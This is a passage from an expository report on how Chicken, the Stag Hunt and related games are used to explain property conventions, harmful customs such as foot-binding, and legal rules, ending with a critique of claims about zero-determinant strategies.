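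Later researchers found other explanations. In a 1998 study subtitled *Do the Hottest Males Always Win?*, Alison Stutt and Pat Willmer argued that residents have an advantage because basking in the sun has warmed their muscles, which helps them fly better. This could also explain Davies's results. A male that had just taken over the patch would be warmer than the one Davies had removed, and two males that had both been basking would be evenly matched.

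Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund, in *Residency Effects in Animal Contests* (2004), rejected both the arbitrary rule and the temperature explanation. They concluded that inherently more aggressive males win more contests and so tend to become residents. The butterfly is therefore no longer good evidence for a rule based on an arbitrary difference. Human cases call for similar caution, because owners may usually win disputes only because people who are good at winning tend to become owners.

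Krier mentions a spider, discussed by Maynard Smith, that seems to follow the opposite rule, newcomer-takes. When one of these spiders enters another's hiding place, the occupant moves out and looks for a new one. This is some evidence that the model's second equilibrium can occur in nature, although a spider that can easily find another hole may have little to gain from fighting.

### Crop shares in Illinois

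In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2001), Young and Mary Burke looked for local conformity in farm contracts. Many Illinois landowners let tenants farm their land in return for a share of the crop. In a 1995 survey, almost all these contracts gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds. Half was usual in the north of the state, and tenants in the south more often got the larger shares.

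Contracts within a district were much more uniform than its soils. If competition alone set the terms, shares should vary with the quality of the land. Suppose a tenant must earn 150 an acre to make farming worthwhile. On land with a crop worth 300 an acre, a half share gives the tenant exactly that. On land with a crop worth 400 an acre, the landlord could take 62.5% and still leave the tenant 150. A half share there would give the tenant 200, although another tenant might accept less.

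Young and Burke explain this by proposing that landlords and tenants want terms that suit the land but also prefer to follow local custom. Burke and colleagues later explained doctors' choices of treatment in much the same way, and their paper's formulas for another example, bribery, can show how this works. Suppose each farm has two neighbours, n of whom use a half share. Let the advantage of a half share over a two-thirds share be n − 0.6 on fertile land and n − 1.4 on poor land. If one neighbour uses each contract, fertile land gets the half share and poor land the two-thirds share. But if both neighbours use the half share, its advantage on poor land is 0.6, so a farm there uses it too. An identical farm whose neighbours both use two thirds will also use two thirds.

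Northern soils are generally more fertile, so one would expect the half share to become customary there. Burke and colleagues report that the predicted link between a region's average conditions and its norm "holds up rather well" in the Illinois data. This is better evidence than uniformity alone, because the model predicts both which custom will prevail in each region and where that custom will suit individual farms badly.

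However, a landlord and tenant who must agree on the same terms but prefer different ones are playing Battle of the Sexes, so their contracts do not test Chicken or the Stag Hunt. They may also choose round fractions simply because these are easy to calculate and save haggling. And the crop share may not be the whole bargain, since a landlord with better land could ask the tenant to pay for more of the seed or fertiliser. The most informative study would compare all the contract terms of similar farms on either side of a boundary between two customs.

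### Foot-binding and genital cutting

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie used a coordination game to explain how a harmful custom can persist and then end quickly. (Infibulation is the most severe form of female genital cutting.) Mackie argued that Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet would have trouble finding a husband. Every family might prefer that nobody bound feet, but a family that stopped alone would put its daughter's marriage at risk. This is close to a Stag Hunt, with the harmful custom as the safe choice.

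Mackie's main evidence was the speed of the change. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to almost none by 1919. Reformers had founded associations to organise the pledges mentioned earlier. In the game, the pledge works because it gives each family enough potential marriage partners among the other families that have made it.

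A rapid decline can also happen when payoffs change. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argue that mothers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at work such as spinning and weaving, and that the practice declined when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of this labour. Earlier, Melissa Brown, Bossen, Gates and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips (2012) studied more than 7,000 rural women and found no clear sign that bound feet had helped them marry into wealthier families. This weakens Mackie's account of marriage, though parents could have believed in a marriage advantage that did not exist.

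Mackie predicted that public pledges could also end female genital cutting. The following year, the village of Malicounda Bambara in Senegal publicly renounced it after an education programme run by the organisation Tostan, and many other villages later made declarations. The convention theory became influential among aid agencies. But a declaration is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because families may join in and still continue the practice privately.

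Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested the theory in 45 communities in the state of Gezira, Sudan, in *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (2015). If families mainly want to do what their neighbours do, nearly every girl in a community should be cut or nearly none should. The researchers looked for henna on the feet of girls starting school, because families there customarily apply it when a girl is cut, and so did not have to rely on parents' answers. Rates varied continuously from low to high across the communities, and families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not.

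This is strong evidence against a game in which every family has the same tipping point and the community is the relevant group. It does not rule out all social influence, because a community might contain several groups that marry separately, each with its own convention. Families may also have different tipping points. If tipping points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 30% of families will stop cutting if at least 30% of others do, 60% will stop if at least 60% do, and so on. Every rate of cutting is then an equilibrium, even though each family's choice depends on what the others do.

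*The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) also examines whom reformers should try to persuade. If 30% of families in the example above have stopped cutting and a programme persuades the next most willing 10%, the share rises to 40% and stays there, because those families would have been the first to follow anyway. If the programme permanently persuades the most resistant 10% instead, the share also rises to 40%, but families with tipping points between 30% and 40% now stop as well. This raises the share to 50%, and the process continues until everyone has stopped. However, the most resistant families are also the hardest to persuade.

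Other researchers find social influence but disagree with Mackie about its source. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found little evidence in Senegal and the Gambia that female genital cutting was mainly a condition of marriage. Cutting mattered more for a young woman's acceptance by other women, including her husband's relatives. Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson (2017) studied 47 ethnic groups in five West African countries and found that a girl was more likely to be cut if the practice was common in her mother's group. In groups where it was common, women who had been cut had more surviving children than those who had not.

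Howard and Gibson's study is unusual because it measured something like a payoff and found that this payoff depended on what others did. But women who were cut may also have differed from other women in wealth or family support, which could affect how many of their children survived. The finding fits a coordination game but does not establish that conformity itself was the cause.

### How to identify the game

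Most of the other studies infer payoffs from behaviour, which can make an explanation circular. Crawford discusses a strong young man who steals from a frail pensioner, and infers from the theft that the thief does not fear a fight and so is not playing Chicken. That may be true, but if researchers infer that people are playing Chicken whenever they respect property and are not playing it whenever they steal, no behaviour could count against the theory. They need evidence of the payoffs that is independent of the choice they are trying to explain.

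The same problem affects explanations based on preferences. Krier notes that the endowment effect may result from the rule that owners keep what they have, rather than cause it, because a possession is worth more to someone who expects others to respect it. Finding that owners value their property more highly therefore does not settle whether the effect or the rule came first.

A direct test is to change what people expect of one another and see whether their choices change. The table shows what the standard payoffs predict for someone who expects few others to yield or cooperate, and for someone who expects most others to. It also includes a person who would yield whatever others did.

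| | Expects one in five to yield or cooperate | Expects nine in ten to yield or cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Yields | Holds out |
| Stag Hunt | Hunts hare | Hunts stag |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Defects |
| Simple preference for yielding | Yields | Yields |

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott used this approach in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). Most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. This suggests that the men's choices depended partly on what they believed other men thought. Learning that support was more common made them more likely to sign up, as one would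 expect in a Stag Hunt but not in Chicken. The information may also have changed some men's own opinions about women working, so researchers should ask about those opinions again afterwards.

For ownership, the most useful cases are disputes over who came first. If people are playing Chicken, fights should be more common when it is unclear who came first, as in Davies's contests between two residents. A newcomer should also become more likely to take the property after learning that the owner will not fight, whereas someone who simply believes that taking it is wrong should still leave it alone.

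People who move between communities offer another test. If Chicagoans who move to New York soon stop reserving parking spaces with chairs, and New Yorkers who move to Chicago start, they are probably responding to what their new neighbours expect. If they keep their old habits even after losing a few chairs, a personal sense of fairness is the better explanation.

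## Legal scholarship: its use of the games, and the charge of outdated tools

Mistaking one game for another can lead to the wrong law as well as the wrong explanation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty for defecting can make everyone better off. In a Stag Hunt, people may need only some assurance that others will cooperate. In Chicken, any rule about who yields favours one side in each dispute. Several legal scholars have complained that their colleagues see Prisoner's Dilemmas almost everywhere.

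Ian Ayres made this complaint in 1990, in a review of a game theory textbook by the economist Eric Rasmusen. Ayres, as quoted by McAdams, called law review articles "mindlessly mired in the game theory 'technology' of the fifties". He complained that countless articles explained the Prisoner's Dilemma again and few went on to even the simplest of the other games. In 1994 Douglas Baird, Robert Gertner and Randal Picker opened their book *Game Theory and the Law* with a similar complaint, that legal scholars had neglected game theory except to use a simple game as a metaphor for collective action problems.

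*Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma* (McAdams 2009) is the published version of the essay that supplied the Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs used in this report. In it, McAdams argued that the complaint was still true. To show this, McAdams searched the law journals in the legal database Westlaw in August 2008.

| Game | Documents that mention it | Compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,051 | |
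| Stag Hunt | 121 | 4% |
| Chicken | 101 | 3% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 75 | 2.5% |
| Any of the last three | 243 | 8% |

The imbalance was shrinking slowly. Since 2002, 1,048 documents had mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma and 104, or 10% as many, had mentioned at least one of the other three games. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives a ratio of about 7% for the earlier years.

The figure for Chicken is probably too low. McAdams searched for the phrase "chicken game", or for "hawk", "dove" and "game" in the same sentence, which would miss an article that mentioned only a "game of chicken", though many writers use that expression without game theory in mind. Even five times as many documents on Chicken would be only a sixth of the Prisoner's Dilemma total.

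But these are counts of mentions, so a passing footnote counts as much as an article built around the game. We also can't tell from them how often lawyers ought to mention each game. To show that, McAdams needed examples of scholars using the Prisoner's Dilemma where it does not fit, and a reason to think that the other games are common.

### Bank runs and prisoners who go free

McAdams's main example of a misused Prisoner's Dilemma is the bank run. Ten documents in the database mentioned bank runs in the same paragraph as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and none mentioned them in the same paragraph as the Stag Hunt. Several called a run a classic Prisoner's Dilemma, arguing that each depositor does best by reaching the bank before the others.

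If that were always true, depositors would empty even a sound bank. But withdrawing takes time and trouble, so the Stag Hunt fits better, with leaving money in the bank as hunting stag and withdrawing it as hunting hare. McAdams accepts that the Prisoner's Dilemma might apply once people doubt the bank, but even then only if withdrawing is better whatever other depositors do.

The choice of model affects the remedy. Suppose a government insures deposits, so that someone who stays during a run gets 3.5 instead of 0, compared with 3 for withdrawing. Staying is then the better choice whatever the others do, and if depositors understand this, the government may never have to pay. A similar guarantee would not solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, raising S to 1 would protect cooperators from the worst outcome, but defecting against them would still yield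 more than cooperating, and the game would become Chicken.

Some scholars have also misdescribed the original Prisoner's Dilemma story. In a 1989 case, *Page v. United States*, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote of two prisoners who could each confess and serve a year or keep silent and serve five, but who would both go free if they could agree to keep silent. That story is a Stag Hunt, as Robert Birmingham pointed out in 1997. McAdams found five more examples of the mistake from the three years before the essay. He suspects that these writers understood the theory but, working from memory, imagined a more realistic situation, in which a prosecutor without a confession has no case.

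These examples prove that the error occurs, but not that it is typical. Ten documents are about 0.3% of those that mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, and McAdams did not take a random sample of the rest.

McAdams suggests two reasons why the Prisoner's Dilemma appeals to lawyers. It has a single equilibrium, so they can make a definite prediction without studying history or culture. And because everyone gains from escaping that equilibrium, a legal penalty is unusually easy to justify. Neither reason applies to a dispute over who should yield.

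### Do 78 possible games show which are common?

McAdams used a list of every possible two-by-two game to argue that the other games are at least as common. The earlier count of 144 treats a game and its mirror image, with the players swapped, as different games. Twelve of the 144 are symmetric, so they have no separate mirror image. The other 132 form 66 pairs, and counting each pair once gives 12 + 66 = 78 games. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the count of 78 in 1966.

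The political scientist Katharina Holzinger sorted the 78 games into types. Among them are the Prisoner's Dilemma and three close variants, five versions of the Stag Hunt, five versions of Battle of the Sexes, and Chicken. McAdams concluded that if payoffs arose at random, the coordination games (the last three types) would be almost three times as common as the Prisoner's Dilemma and its variants, by 11 to 4.

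That ratio depends on how broadly one defines each type. Strictly defined, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are each one game of the 78, so counting games gives no reason to expect one more often than the other. The 78 games would also not be equally likely in a random draw, because a game with a separate mirror image can come up in two ways. Even under the broad definitions, 63 of the 78 games belong to neither type, so both types would be fairly rare if payoffs were random.

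A larger problem, which McAdams partly concedes, is that payoffs do not occur at random but come from the costs and benefits of particular activities. In Doebeli and Hauert's model of shared work, for example, the cost of the job determines whether the game is Snowdrift or a Prisoner's Dilemma. If costs were spread evenly from zero to twice the benefit, the two games would be equally common. If most costs were near the top of that range, the Prisoner's Dilemma would be more common. The Stag Hunt would not occur in either case.

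Lawyers also see an unrepresentative set of coordination problems, because people settle many without help and legislatures have already changed the payoffs in many others by attaching penalties. To find out which games are common in legal disputes, researchers could ask the parties in a sample of cases to rank the four outcomes, since counting the possible payoff tables doesn't show how often each game occurs.

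McAdams's argument about repeated games, illustrated earlier by the farmers' fence, is stronger because it does not depend on these frequencies. It comes from Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, political scientists who studied treaties. Suppose two countries agree to lower their tariffs, and one then passes a health law that keeps out the other's goods. They may use different standards to judge whether the law breaks the treaty. In McAdams's version of their game, the countries get 3 and 2 if both follow one standard, and 2 and 3 if both follow the other. If they follow different standards, each gets 1, the same as if both had abandoned the treaty. Choosing a standard is therefore a Battle of the Sexes within the Prisoner's Dilemma.

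### Too few simple games, or games that are too simple?

The charge of outdated tools combines the complaint that lawyers pick the wrong simple game with the complaint that they rely on simple games at all, when game theorists now have models of learning, evolution, hidden information and bargaining over time.

McAdams makes the first complaint and deliberately leaves the second aside. He acknowledges that most current game theory builds a new model for each situation instead of picking one with a familiar name. He nevertheless chose games no harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because any lawyer who can follow that game can follow Chicken. He compares using only the Prisoner's Dilemma to using mathematics only for "odd numbers between twelve and two hundred". Rasmusen, in *Law and Game Theory*, similarly defends simplification, arguing that it reveals interactions that the details would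 hide.

The two complaints have different remedies. A scholar who mistakes a bank run for a Prisoner's Dilemma needs a different payoff table, and a computer simulation that started from the same payoffs would repeat the mistake. But a scholar who wants to know why owners keep their property needs more than a table, since a rule that newcomers take it is also an equilibrium of the same game. A more recent charge, that new results on repeated games overturn legal accounts of Chicken, differs from both complaints because it concerns whether those accounts are correct.

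### Law as a focal point

The most developed legal use of Chicken is McAdams's theory that law can change behaviour by creating a focal point. It starts from Schelling's example of a bystander who begins directing cars at a busy junction after the traffic lights fail. The bystander has no official authority and cannot punish anyone. But when the bystander waves one driver on and signals another to stop, each driver can see what the other has been told. The driver told to stop now expects the other to go, so stopping is the safer choice.

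A court ruling or a statute can work in the same way if both sides know about it and would rather give way than fight. McAdams applies this to boundary disputes between neighbours, where open conflict might mean a shouting match, the end of a friendship or violence. A rule that clearly names one neighbour as the owner leads both to expect that neighbour to insist. This effect operates alongside any fear of punishment or respect for law, so it is hard to isolate outside the laboratory.

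Medieval Iceland is close to a natural test, because it had elaborate laws and courts but no state officials to enforce judgments. The winner had to gather relatives and enforce the judgment in person. McAdams, drawing on work by the historian William Miller, argues that once a court had named a winner, people expected the winner to fight, and the loser found it harder to recruit support. This explains how a court without police could matter. But the threat behind the judgment was a blood feud, a severe penalty even without a state to impose it. Relatives may also have deserted the loser because they thought the court was right.

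Tom Ginsburg and McAdams found that countries usually comply with the International Court of Justice in territorial disputes, and attributed this to the court's power to create a focal point. Countries would often rather settle a border than hold out for the last strip of land, which fits Chicken. But governments that agree to go to court may already be willing to accept a loss, so high compliance does not show how much the judgment itself contributed.

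A case from Chicago shows more clearly how a law's message can matter apart from its penalties. White homeowners had signed covenants not to sell to Black buyers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that courts could not enforce such covenants. Richard Brooks, in a study that McAdams describes, found that the covenants continued to support segregation. Brooks modelled the white owners as playing a Stag Hunt, in which each wanted to stay if the neighbours stayed but to sell quickly if the neighbours sold. Owners, estate agents and government agencies could still infer from the covenants what to expect of one another. This supports the claim that a legal document can coordinate people without enforcement. It also shows that a focal point can preserve an injustice after courts stop enforcing it.

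### When the same people always have to yield

McAdams also used Chicken to explain discrimination. Suppose everyone follows the owner-keeps rule with people of their own sex, but men hold out against women and women yield to men, whoever owns the property. A woman who resists alone gets the worst payoff, so this pattern is an equilibrium, and in time men own everything, even if they are no stronger than women and value the property no more.

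An experiment by Håkan Holm suggests that people do use sex as a cue in this way, though in Battle of the Sexes rather than Chicken. Players knew only their partner's sex. In Sweden, 68% of players tried for their own preferred outcome against a woman and 48% against a man. A second Swedish experiment gave almost the same figures, and in the United States the figures were 50% and 38%. The cue helped mixed pairs to coordinate, but men earned between 27% and 63% more than women.

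Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepted the basic focal-point theory but argued that it is weakest in the many social conflicts where the same group always has to yield and also has more to lose from a fight. McAdams's standard examples instead give both players the same payoffs and let them change places, as drivers do. In one of Wax's examples, a player loses 15 by resisting an aggressive opponent instead of yielding, while the opponent would lose only 4 in the same position.

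This creates two difficulties for a law that relies on its message alone. Race and sex are already conspicuous, so people may settle on a rule based on them before any law can suggest another. Once the rule exists, those who would gain most from changing it take the greatest risk by acting first. When a crash meant a loss of 1 for one driver and 6 for the other, the first would hold out only if the chance of the other yielding was above 1/3, and the second only if it was above 3/4. If a new law persuaded everyone that half the other side would now yield, the first driver would hold out but the second would not.

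Such rules sometimes change, and Wax and McAdams disagree about who starts the change. McAdams gave the main role to "cranks", people who lose unusually little from conflict. Wax gave it to members of the disadvantaged group who are morally outraged and willing to make sacrifices, with the law encouraging their sense of grievance. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, the first people to abandon a norm tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming, which seems closer to McAdams's account. But the players were not resisting a group that benefited at their expense, so the experiment could not test Wax's account.

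McAdams's later essay brings the two accounts closer together by combining the games. Members of different groups play Chicken with each other, while members of the disadvantaged group play a Stag Hunt among themselves, because resistance works only if enough of them join in. The Stag Hunt part draws on Dennis Chong's study of the American civil rights movement. Chong argued that people who took part in a successful boycott or march earned their community's respect, while those who stayed away risked its contempt. A failed protest brought little of either. People therefore wanted to join if they expected others to, and leaders had to convince them that the movement would succeed. A law could help by making success seem more likely, even if it did nothing at first to persuade the other side to yield.

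### Convention or collective action in the origin of property

In his work on property, Krier makes a related charge, that legal scholars have nearly always explained property as something people set up together. The usual starting point is a 1967 article by the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that property rights appear when their benefits exceed the cost of establishing them. His main example was an Indigenous community in Labrador whose members could at first all hunt beaver anywhere. After European traders began buying furs in the early 1700s, hunting increased, beaver became scarcer, and the community divided the land into family territories.

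Krier objects that this account does not explain who added up the costs and benefits or how everyone agreed on the result. Umbeck's account of the gold-rush codes has the same gap. Krier compares the theory to intelligent design. In the alternative, which he compares to Darwinian evolution, property arises as a convention from people's separate choices. Under a convention such as owner-keeps, nobody has to choose a system for the group.

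When a resource becomes more valuable, Demsetz would expect property rights to develop, while Krier's version of the Hawk-Dove model implies that respect for possession could collapse. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, an injury lowers a player's payoff by 6. If the prize is worth more than 6, fighting is better than yielding even when the owner resists. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and people need penalties or a government to prevent fights.

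The Labrador case does not decide between Demsetz's theory and the convention theory. Territories appeared as furs rose in value, which fits Demsetz. But this is also consistent with the convention theory, which predicts that a convention will collapse only if the value of the prize exceeds the harm from injury, and few people would risk their lives for a beaver pelt. The case also fits Demsetz less well than the article suggested, because Krier cites evidence that the beaver population fell sharply even with the territories.

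Krier himself combines the two theories. Conventions can explain why people respect someone's claim to what they are holding, or to a field they have visibly planted and left for the day. They cannot explain mortgages, trusts or rights that begin only when somebody dies, because a convention needs a cue that strangers can read at a glance. Once governments existed, they could add these refinements, but on this account they did not have to invent property first.

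### Which rules last, and are they good ones?

In *Property as Emergent Order*, Crawford criticises lawyers' habit of treating official law as the main source of order, and asks which cues a convention can use. Crawford proposes that a cue must be easy to apply, work in groups of any size, settle every possible pair of claims, and be hard to fake.

A rule that the more deserving person wins fails because people would disagree about who that is. A rule that small cars yield to large ones does not settle which of two small cars should yield. A rule that blondes win fails because people would dye their hair. "First come, first served" meets all four requirements, which may be why it governs cinema seats and much of property law. People depart from it mainly where the stakes are very high, as in a hospital emergency department.

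These requirements explain why possession is a good cue, but they explain less well why the possessor wins. The newcomer-takes rule uses the same visible fact, so it is just as easy to apply and works for just as many people. That rule may be easier to cheat, since an owner could walk away and return as the newcomer. This would give the owner-keeps rule an advantage, but probably a small one where leaving and returning takes much effort.

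A rule can meet all four requirements and still be inefficient. Crawford imagines a junction where drivers give way to traffic from the right. A freight depot then opens on one of the roads, so heavy lorries must keep stopping for small cars. The two drivers' payoffs total 6 under the old rule and would total 13 under the reverse rule. No driver can change the rule alone without risking a crash. A new road sign could change everyone's expectations at once, so in this case the focal-point theory gives a reason for legal intervention.

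Mahoney and Sanchirico (2001), in *Competing Norms and Social Evolution*, asked whether the fittest norm is efficient. They were responding to legal scholars who emphasised how much order comes from informal norms and were cautiously optimistic about the results. *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* gives several reasons for doubt, including unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. The Stag Hunt provides another reason, independent of these. When mistakes are rare and equally likely, hunting hare outlasts hunting stag, although everyone would prefer the stag. A norm's survival is therefore poor evidence that a court should adopt it, especially if the norm also harms people outside the group that follows it.

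### How much of the charge still holds

McAdams exempted from his complaint the formal modellers, many of them trained economists, who publish mostly in peer-reviewed journals of law and economics. The exemption covers a good deal of work. *Game Theory Applied to Law*, in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, lists studies of litigation and of social norms in organisations, and Edward Elgar's *Game Theory and the Law* collects 20 articles published between 1973 and 2001. The complaint therefore applies to what most law professors read and write in general law reviews, not to legal scholarship as a whole.

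General law reviews have also published work using newer methods, including Picker's grid simulations and Mahoney and Sanchirico's article, both of which appeared before McAdams ran the searches. In 2000, Wax listed eight works that used Chicken, on subjects from marriage to constitutions, though three were still unpublished. Krier and Crawford later brought evolutionary models of property to legal readers. Some legal scholars therefore knew of these methods, but a handful of articles does not show that most used them. Krier found that legal writers on the evolution of property usually ignored the convention theory or gave it a footnote or a paragraph.

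Buchanan's *Tech for Tech's Sake* (2007) made the opposite complaint, that game theory in law reviews had produced little insight and would probably continue to disappoint. Replacing one game with another would not answer this. The best reply is a case in which the game changes the conclusion. In the bank run, for example, the game points to a different remedy, and Wax's analysis identifies when a law's message is likely to fail. An article that only attaches the name "Chicken" to a quarrel whose outcome everyone already understands would support Buchanan's complaint.

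The age of a method is also a poor guide to its value. A Stag Hunt table is enough to show that a bank can be either stable or in a panic. Evolutionary models and simulations help with questions the table leaves open, such as which convention will spread, but their answers depend on how people learn. A legal scholar relying on Foley and colleagues' simulations would expect newcomers to take property, while one relying on Kokko and colleagues' model would expect owners to keep it. Citing the newer method is useful only if the scholar also has evidence about how the people in question behave.

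McAdams's counts cover law journals only up to August 2008, so they are not evidence about what lawyers write in 2026. Repeating the searches would show whether the other games have become more popular, but it would be more useful to read a random sample of recent articles and check whether the facts in each match the game the author names and, if not, whether the legal recommendation would change.

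## Zero-determinant strategies and the claim that legal accounts of Chicken are wrong

Ayres and McAdams complained that lawyers rely on too few games. In *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School*, Kenney (2023) makes the stronger charge that legal scholars have the wrong answers to the games they do use. Kenney uses "the Chicago School" to mean the tradition in law and economics, associated with Richard Posner, that assumes people act rationally and treats legal rules as prices on behaviour.

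According to Kenney, these scholars justify tort and criminal law with games in which selfish players harm each other unless the law penalises them. In Picker's model of a motorist and a pedestrian, for example, taking care costs the motorist $10. Without liability, an accident costs the motorist nothing, so he takes no care. The pedestrian, who would suffer $100 of harm, then gains nothing by being careful either. Liability gives the motorist a reason to take care.

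When the same players meet repeatedly, many Chicago models rely on Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Others use harsher strategies that retaliate permanently after a single betrayal. Kenney objects that both can lead to cycles of revenge. Kenney argues that research since 2012 on zero-determinant strategies shows that generosity does better, and that "pure cooperation" is the best answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Snowdrift in the long run. Kenney therefore wants lawyers to redesign institutions around compassion and forgiveness.

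Kenney also argues that punishment works badly in practice. Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about its painkiller OxyContin and agreed to pay over $600 million. According to plaintiffs, its opioid sales still rose from $800 million in 2006 to $3 billion in 2015. Deterrence failed seriously here, but that doesn't show that game theory is wrong. If penalties are prices, one would expect a company to keep selling a product that earns far more than the penalty.

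### What Picker and Ayres were discussing

Kenney quotes Picker and Ayres to show that lawyers depend on outdated games, but changes the subject of both quotations. Kenney says games such as Chicken and Snowdrift supply "much of the formal apparatus" in writing about norms. Picker was describing simple two-by-two games in general and named neither. The rest of the quotation, about conventions and spontaneous order, comes from Picker's next sentence, which describes Sugden's book. Sugden did use Chicken, so Kenney's wording is defensible for that game, but the passage does not mention Snowdrift. Five pages earlier, Picker had already urged scholars to move beyond freestanding two-by-two games.

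Kenney's change to Ayres's complaint matters more. Kenney applies the phrase about the "technology" of the fifties to analysis of "the Prisoner's Dilemma and other 2 x 2 games", but Ayres's complaint, as McAdams quotes it, was that lawyers used the other games too little. Ayres's review also appeared in 1990, so it cannot support a claim that lawyers missed a discovery made in 2012.

### How one player can control the other's average

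William Press, a computational biologist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist, discovered zero-determinant strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They studied strategies that depend only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson also proved that an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage against it.

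One player can choose probabilities that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. These strategies are called "zero-determinant" because a determinant equals zero in the proof. Lars Roemheld's thesis, *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, extends the result to Chicken and other symmetric games.

Suppose that driver A wants driver B to average exactly 1 in repeated Chicken, with the usual payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1. A can use these probabilities:

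| Last round | B's payoff | Chance that A yields next | Average change in A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yielded | 2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Only A yielded | 4 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| Only B yielded | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Neither yielded | −1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |

The last column counts yielding as 1 and holding out as 0. In every row, the average change is a quarter of the difference between 1 and B's payoff. When B gets more than 1, A becomes less likely to yield, and when B gets less than 1, A becomes more likely to. Because A's choice is always 0 or 1, it cannot keep rising or falling, so over a long series the changes must average zero and B's payoff must average 1.

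If B always yields, A yields half the time, and B averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If B always holds out, A yields in 40% of rounds, and B averages 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. A, however, averages 3 in the first case and −0.6 in the second.

Roemheld shows that in a symmetric game, A can fix B's average payoff at any value from the larger of S and P to the smaller of R and T. With the payoffs used here, the range is 0 to 2 in Chicken and 2 to 3 in Snowdrift. These limits follow from what B can do alone. In Chicken, if B always yields, B gets either 0 or 2 in every round, so A cannot hold B's average below 0 or guarantee B more than 2.

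The proof assumes that the game repeats forever and that later rounds count as much as earlier ones. In Roemheld's simulations, average payoffs typically came close to their long-run values within a few hundred rounds. Drivers who share a bridge might meet that often, but neighbours are unlikely to dispute the same boundary hundreds of times.

### Extortion and generosity

An extortionate strategy gives its user the larger share of any gain. For example, A can force its average payoff to be twice B's by yielding with probability 3/4 after both players yielded, 1/2 after only B yielded, 1/8 after neither yielded, and 0 after only A yielded. B then does best by always yielding, which earns B an average of 4/3 and A an average of 8/3.

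But B can retaliate by always holding out. B then averages −4/9 and A averages −8/9, because the rule that makes A gain twice as much as B also makes A lose twice as much. Roemheld points out that such retaliation is impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its conventional payoffs. It works in Chicken because a crash is worse for both drivers than what each could guarantee by yielding. A can avoid this by measuring gains from the crash payoff of −1 instead of from 0, but then A's gain can be at most five times B's. A reaches that limit by holding out every time.

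A generous strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation as its reference point, and when the players average less than that, its user falls further below it than the other player. A generous driver might always yield after both yielded, half the time after only one did and a quarter of the time after neither did. If the other driver always yields, both get 2. If the other never yields, the generous driver averages −2/3 and the other averages 2/3, which are 8/3 and 4/3 below 2.

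Tit for Tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy, which keeps the two players' average payoffs equal. Kenney's presentation of zero-determinant strategies as a new class that defeats Tit for Tat is therefore misleading. The useful comparison is between more and less forgiving strategies.

### Which versions do well?

In 2012 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reran a famous tournament by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, and added zero-determinant strategies. One of these, Extort-2, kept its gain above P at twice its opponent's. A generous one, ZDGTFT-2, kept its shortfall from R at twice its opponent's. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, where R = 2 and P = 0, an opponent who averaged 1 would leave Extort-2 with 2 and ZDGTFT-2 with 0. (The main text of Kenney's article gives Extort-2's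 formula for ZDGTFT-2, but a caption has it right.)

The generous strategy earned the highest total in the tournament, more than Tit for Tat, although it never outscored its opponent in any match. Always defecting won every match but earned the lowest total. This is good evidence that beating each opponent is different from doing well overall.

Roemheld notes that the ranking also depends on which strategies take part. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well in all conditions. So no single strategy, generous or otherwise, is correct for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

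Extortion can also work against people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired people with computer players. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners have a further advantage when being more competitive brings a bonus.

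In an evolving population, extortioners have to play against each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, unless their users can recognise one another. *The Art of War*, a later study of population games, also emphasises how a strategy does against itself.

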